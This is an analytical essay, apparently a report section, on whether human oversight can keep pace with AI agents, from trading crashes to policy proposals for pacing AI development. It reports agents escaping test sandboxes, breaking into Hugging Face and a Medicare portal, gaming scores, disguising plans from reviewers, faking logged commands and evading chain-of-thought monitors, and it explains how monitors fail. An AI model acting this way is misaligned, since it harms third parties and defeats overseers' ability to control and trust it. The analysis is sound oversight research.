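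Records from other projects also show many unreviewed changes, but it is less clear that AI is the reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about half in early 2024, before agents were in use.

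*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents for popular projects in another collection of public code had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. These figures probably overstate how often changes go unread, because a maintainer can read a change and accept it without leaving a record.

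### When approval becomes a habit

Requiring approval for each action works only if the person pays attention, and attention fades with repetition. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when rushed. Researchers call this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both name it as a core weakness of their safeguards, and that asking people to approve every action is already running into difficulty.

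Some users stop reviewing what agents do altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything.

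*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people to approve actions more often can make them less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 300 actions and one of them is harmful. One safeguard sends a person only the five that look riskiest. These include the harmful one 80% of the time, and the person reads five requests carefully enough to catch 90% of bad ones, so the harmful action is stopped 72% of the time. Another safeguard sends all 300, and by the end the person catches only 20% of bad actions. The second safeguard looks stricter but would let through almost three times as many harmful actions.

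People approve things they shouldn't for reasons other than fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants wrote rules in advance about which actions an agent had to ask about. Under these rules, the agent took 148 actions that went beyond what it should have done, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. This design blocked fewer such actions than an ordinary system of approval requests did. The paper mentions fatigue as something that longer use could add, so the approvals probably had other causes. The agent was waiting for people to answer, so its speed didn't prevent them from refusing.

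One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues combine this with a longer-term worry, based on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A programmer who supervises agents all day gradually loses touch with the code, and a beginner may never learn enough to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train later models on people's responses, including their careless approvals.

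If Mitchell and colleagues are right, premise 6 overestimates people, because people lose skill while the machines get faster. But theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports or early studies. Loss of skill also doesn't always lead to more harm. Airline pilots fly by hand much less than they used to, and airline travel has become much safer. But aircraft makers and airlines had decades to design cockpits and training around what people can attend to, and Mitchell and colleagues' main complaint is that developers of AI agents have barely started doing this.

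### When trading programs go wrong

Financial markets offer a useful precedent because traders gave fast decisions to computers long before anyone built AI agents. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. Markets were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 pm, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of an index of 500 large companies) worth about $4.1 billion, according to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Fast-trading firms then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster.

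According to the two market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours. The contracts lost over 5% of their value in one stretch of four and a half minutes, and then a five-second automatic halt stopped the slide. In the wider stock market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton said there was no one culprit.

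Speed was the problem here. Nobody could have noticed the fall, worked out its cause, agreed on a response and carried it out in four and a half minutes. Regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation. At the pace of the earlier sale, people would have had hours to respond. But someone had chosen, under no time pressure, to use a program that ignored the price.

Staff at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had more warning. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers but not the eighth. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server began sending orders but did not track whether earlier ones had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million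 a minute.

In the 90 minutes or so before the market opened, another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. The firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. When the trouble started, staff misunderstood it and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse.

Both speed and poor monitoring contributed to Knight's loss. The same people would probably have coped with a slower machine, because 45 minutes of confusion would have cost little at the pace of a human trader. Better monitoring would probably also have been enough, even with a machine just as fast, because one person reading one email could have prevented the whole loss.

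### The road to the Hugging Face attack

The same two questions apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to follow the four delays:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes on a shared internal service |
| about 26 May | Agents get internet access they shouldn't have, and an internal team observes this and the notes |
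| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, staff trace it to the test, and those on call advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down the same day |
| 7 July | Testing resumes on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
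| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents and begin containing them |

Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, because it counts the preparations.

People took about two weeks from the first notes to notice the problem, and much longer to understand it. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 55 days after an internal team had seen them breaking the rules. The most important decision came on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, when staff let the test continue. People moved quickly once they decided to act. On 20 July, responders removed 22 accounts the agents had created and shut down hundreds of their message areas within hours.

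Reading speed caused none of the longest delays. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. Set-up mistakes also made the attack easier. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the shared service, and some tasks were impossible to complete as intended, so agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. But the staff's job was harder than the table suggests, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things.

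Reading a small share of the agents' records might have been enough to detect the attack. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). As in the case of 700 above, a random 1% sample of all the agents' records would almost certainly have included at least one attacker. The reviewer would still have had to reach the right part of a very long record in time, but many agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

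OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, so some doubt is reasonable. If it is even roughly right, people had time to stop the attack but no working alarm. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes the incident as a sign that machines can now coordinate faster than institutions can oversee them. That seems true of the attack itself, but the two months of misunderstanding beforehand had causes other than machine speed.

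Speed mattered more after 5 July, when staff closed the route the agents had used to reach the internet. Staff restarted testing on 7 July, and by just after midnight on 8 July, agents had found another way out. The repair lasted about a day, though staff may have expected it to solve the problem. Such fixes last less time against hundreds of agents that keep trying than against a human attacker who has to sleep.

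On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems. This time staff took the alert seriously and removed the agents' access early the next day. By then, according to Axios, the agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A response within a day would have been early enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but it was too slow to protect the secrets.

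The number of messages made it very hard for people to reconstruct events. From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, agents posted a message or file about every six seconds. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would have taken one person 73 working days. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that in about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the cases were small, and OpenAI says nothing of this kind altered the logs its own monitors use.

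Hugging Face had a similar problem and solved it faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software using a language model flagged the intrusion, and that other models went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the attackers had spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay was due to the attack happening on a weekend.

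### The Medicare portal

Another case that summer took even longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. In September, the Associated Press reported the company's disclosure that its agents had probed US government sites.

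Machine speed can't explain a gap of that length. In those weeks, a person could have read four times everything one agent wrote in a full day at the Standard rate. Either OpenAI's systems didn't flag the access, or they did and nobody followed it up, and in both cases a slower agent would probably have gone unnoticed for just as long. The delay also affected the response to the alert of 27 June, which came nine days after the access. If the people on call had known that the company's agents had already got into a government portal, they might have stopped the test.

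## Ways to keep human decisions in step with AI

To correct errors in time, people can use AI systems that notice problems faster than humans do, slow down the systems doing the work, or settle the important questions before any fast work starts. AI companies tried all three in 2026.

### Letting AI watch AI

A program that watches an agent can read as fast as the agent writes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company set up after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which study the agent's actions and reasoning. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the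 activity if they can't.

If this works as planned, people can stop an agent about an hour after it does something alarming, rather than weeks later, as in the Hugging Face case. Under the rule, staff should also stop a test if they are merely in doubt, whereas in June they let one continue after an alert. But people who are wrongly certain can still dismiss an alert, and a fast agent can do a lot in an hour.

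OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run only about 83% as many agents if it monitored them all. Forecasters model crowding among researchers with exponents from 0.4 to 0.75, which implies that the company would lose 7% to 13% of its output. That seems a small loss in exchange for noticing an attack, though a company in a close race may disagree.

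### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Supervision also depends on alignment research, work on making AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* how this research could keep up now that models help to build their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a partial answer that August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In their experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

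Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could build on it. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

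(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 60% to 90% on a benchmark would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks together, and a method scored zero overall if any one of them did not improve.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

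The same paper compares the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. These researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea every time, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150.

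Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers each had to commit to an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts and keep the best. Taking the best of 150 also rewards luck. If all the methods were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the score without harming the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

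A fair conclusion is that agents can search through far more methods than people can. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, let agents search, and then refine what the agents find. People would still make the most important decision, what to measure, but they would make it before the search begins.

A smaller experiment tested whether a model can help align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After Sonnet's best attempt, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training before the experiment. Nobody knows whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

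Chen and colleagues could work quickly because each test took half an hour. They warn that more serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

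### When the watcher has the same blind spots

In the Chen study, Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted a model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the paper's reported successes came from cheating. Opus 4.8 also confirmed the cases of cheating, so the count excludes any it failed to recognise.

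Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could go wrong even if the agents don't cheat. The research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe model. Bowkis and colleagues expect this on tasks where success is a matter of judgement and people judge badly. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, so their results don't show how well agents would do on such tasks.

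Someone also has to check the monitors. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. People can test a monitor with less reading than it would take to do its job, for example by planting 100 records of known misbehaviour and counting how many it flags. However, this only tests for the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

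### Astra's hidden reasoning

Much of this monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra could evade its monitors when told to in tests. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

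OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model that behaves better but is harder to monitor may be an improvement. But worse monitoring also weakens the evidence for good behaviour, at least where that evidence comes from reading the model's reasoning.

Part of the concern was about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of a looped Transformer, a network that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more thinking before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for legible reasoning.

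Such a standard would have to withstand commercial pressure for speed. Models answer sooner when they write out less of their reasoning, but a monitor can keep up with a fast agent only if the agent leaves a record to check.

### Circuit breakers and speed limits

Financial markets deal with fast trading programs partly by halting trading. The five-second halt during the Flash Crash was too short for anyone to work out the cause, so it must have helped mainly by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another. Longer halts also give people time to think. US stock exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes when the main index falls 7% in a day, except near the close.

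People can take their time agreeing on the rule for a trading halt, and a computer applies it as soon as prices cross a threshold. The rule also binds every trader at once, so nobody loses business by stopping. AI has no single public number like a share price that shows when something is going wrong. A company can count failed logins or deleted files, but AI agents can cause harm without producing many of either.

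A limit on how fast agents act reduces the damage they can do before anyone recognises it. If agents can take at most *r* irreversible actions an hour and people need *H* hours to respond, at most *r* × *H* of those actions can go wrong before someone stops them. If agents can make 20 payments an hour and people respond within an hour, a company could lose at most 20 payments. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because a thousand agents that can each make 20 payments an hour could make 20,000. It doesn't need to slow down reading, drafting or calculation, which are usually easy to undo.

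A company can also limit how long an agent runs before it has to stop and hand in its work, which would give people regular chances to check it. But OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a shared service, so a plan can continue after the agent that started it has stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn, two leading companies stopped some of their own development:

| Company | What it stopped | Length | Circumstances |
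|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs first |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
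| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports the 11-day period, which ended on 1 October. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

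These were partial stops. OpenAI says that the first one didn't halt all its research, and it launched Astra only weeks later. All of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI used much of the time to repair its training and testing environments. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed. The pauses show that a company can stop for a week or two and get useful work done, some of it by AI, but not that it would stop for a year.

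### What a one-month review costs

Suppose AI progress runs ten times faster than before, but a safety review still takes a month. During the review, the field makes ten months of progress at the old rate. If the company keeps developing in the meantime, the reviewed model is the equivalent of ten months out of date by the end. If the company waits, it gives up that progress and may fall equally far behind a rival that didn't wait. At this speed, OpenAI's two-week pause would have meant giving up almost five months of progress at the old rate.

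Faster reviewing would help only partly. Suppose 24 of the 30 days go to tests and analysis, which AI can do ten times as fast, and the other six to people discussing the results. The review then takes 8.4 days, during which the field makes as much progress as it used to make in nearly three months. Even if the tests took no time at all, the field would still make two months' worth of progress during the six days of discussion. To get back to one month's worth per review, people would have to decide in three days or progress would have to slow down.

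The tenfold speedup is an illustration, and the actual acceleration may be far smaller. If progress were three times as fast as before, the original one-month review would span what used to be three months of progress.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a US think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A government could build the capacity to slow research without ever using it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement and lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories.

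In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he didn't ask them to stop training. He cited the Hugging Face attack and said AI had started to speed up its own development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, and that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits before seeking agreement with authoritarian states.

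He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He says there is now plenty to study, and an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reply to people who ask what a slowdown would be for, but it's still unclear how much alignment research would achieve in that time.

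The proposal divided the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with it. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from it but does little about accidents inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

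Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, each company can stop when it finds a problem, which works if it finds the problem in time and is in a position to stop. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and in late September he presented a voluntary accord under which they would work with outside auditors or evaluators.

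Others objected to who was proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't weaken the case for slowing down.

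By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors on its own. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

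### Checking that a company has slowed down

A company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. A data centre is hard to hide, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is running existing models for customers or training a new one. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside some banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for having them. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, too late to have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

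The companies were slower to accept what independent review involves. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

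Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun working inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined secrets, and METR can publicly question those cuts. The models' design stays off limits. That is unfortunate if new designs make reasoning harder to read, though METR may still be able to measure the effect.

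Six people are as short of reading time as any other supervisors. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and says something will go unreviewed.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised. The agreements followed a dispute in October over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

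Checking what another country does will be harder still. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports, but China may not want to slow its research under those conditions.

### Deciding before the work starts

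People can avoid having to match an AI agent's speed by making their decisions before it starts. They can take a week to decide what the agent is for, which systems it may access and which of its actions need human approval. The agent then works at full speed within those limits. People can also make more of its actions reversible, for example with nightly backups.

Deciding early gives people more time, but they know less and have to foresee what will matter. The fund manager behind the Flash Crash failed to foresee it, and in the experiment on permission policies, rules that people wrote in advance did worse than ordinary approval requests.

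For AI development, the equivalent is a safety case, a written argument with evidence for each step that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. A rule could require a developer to produce one before training continues. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer would have to support in order to continue safely:

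- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while in use inside the company.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

Astra's results make the last claim harder to support. The second claim is difficult to support for any system that makes a very large number of decisions. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use. At that rate, agents that make ten million decisions a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. Training also changes the model, so a safety case from the start of a training run may not hold for the model at the end.

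A safety case also has to affect what the developer does next. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI came close to what Apollo wants when it held its largest run and demanded more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but it decided for itself when the evidence was good enough.

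The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed it. According to the National Law Review, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for many systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

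The Act sets no maximum response time. A system with a stop button might formally satisfy the duty even if its operator learns of a problem too late to press it, although a court could decide that such oversight isn't effective. The duty applies only to products in use, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which were taking a test inside a research cluster.

Laws take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who takes a day to say hello. A legislature can partly make up for this by deciding in advance what should happen when a model crosses some threshold, as stock exchanges do for a falling market. OpenAI has set rules of this kind for itself. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. However, OpenAI can rewrite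 its rules whenever it likes, which it could not do with a law.
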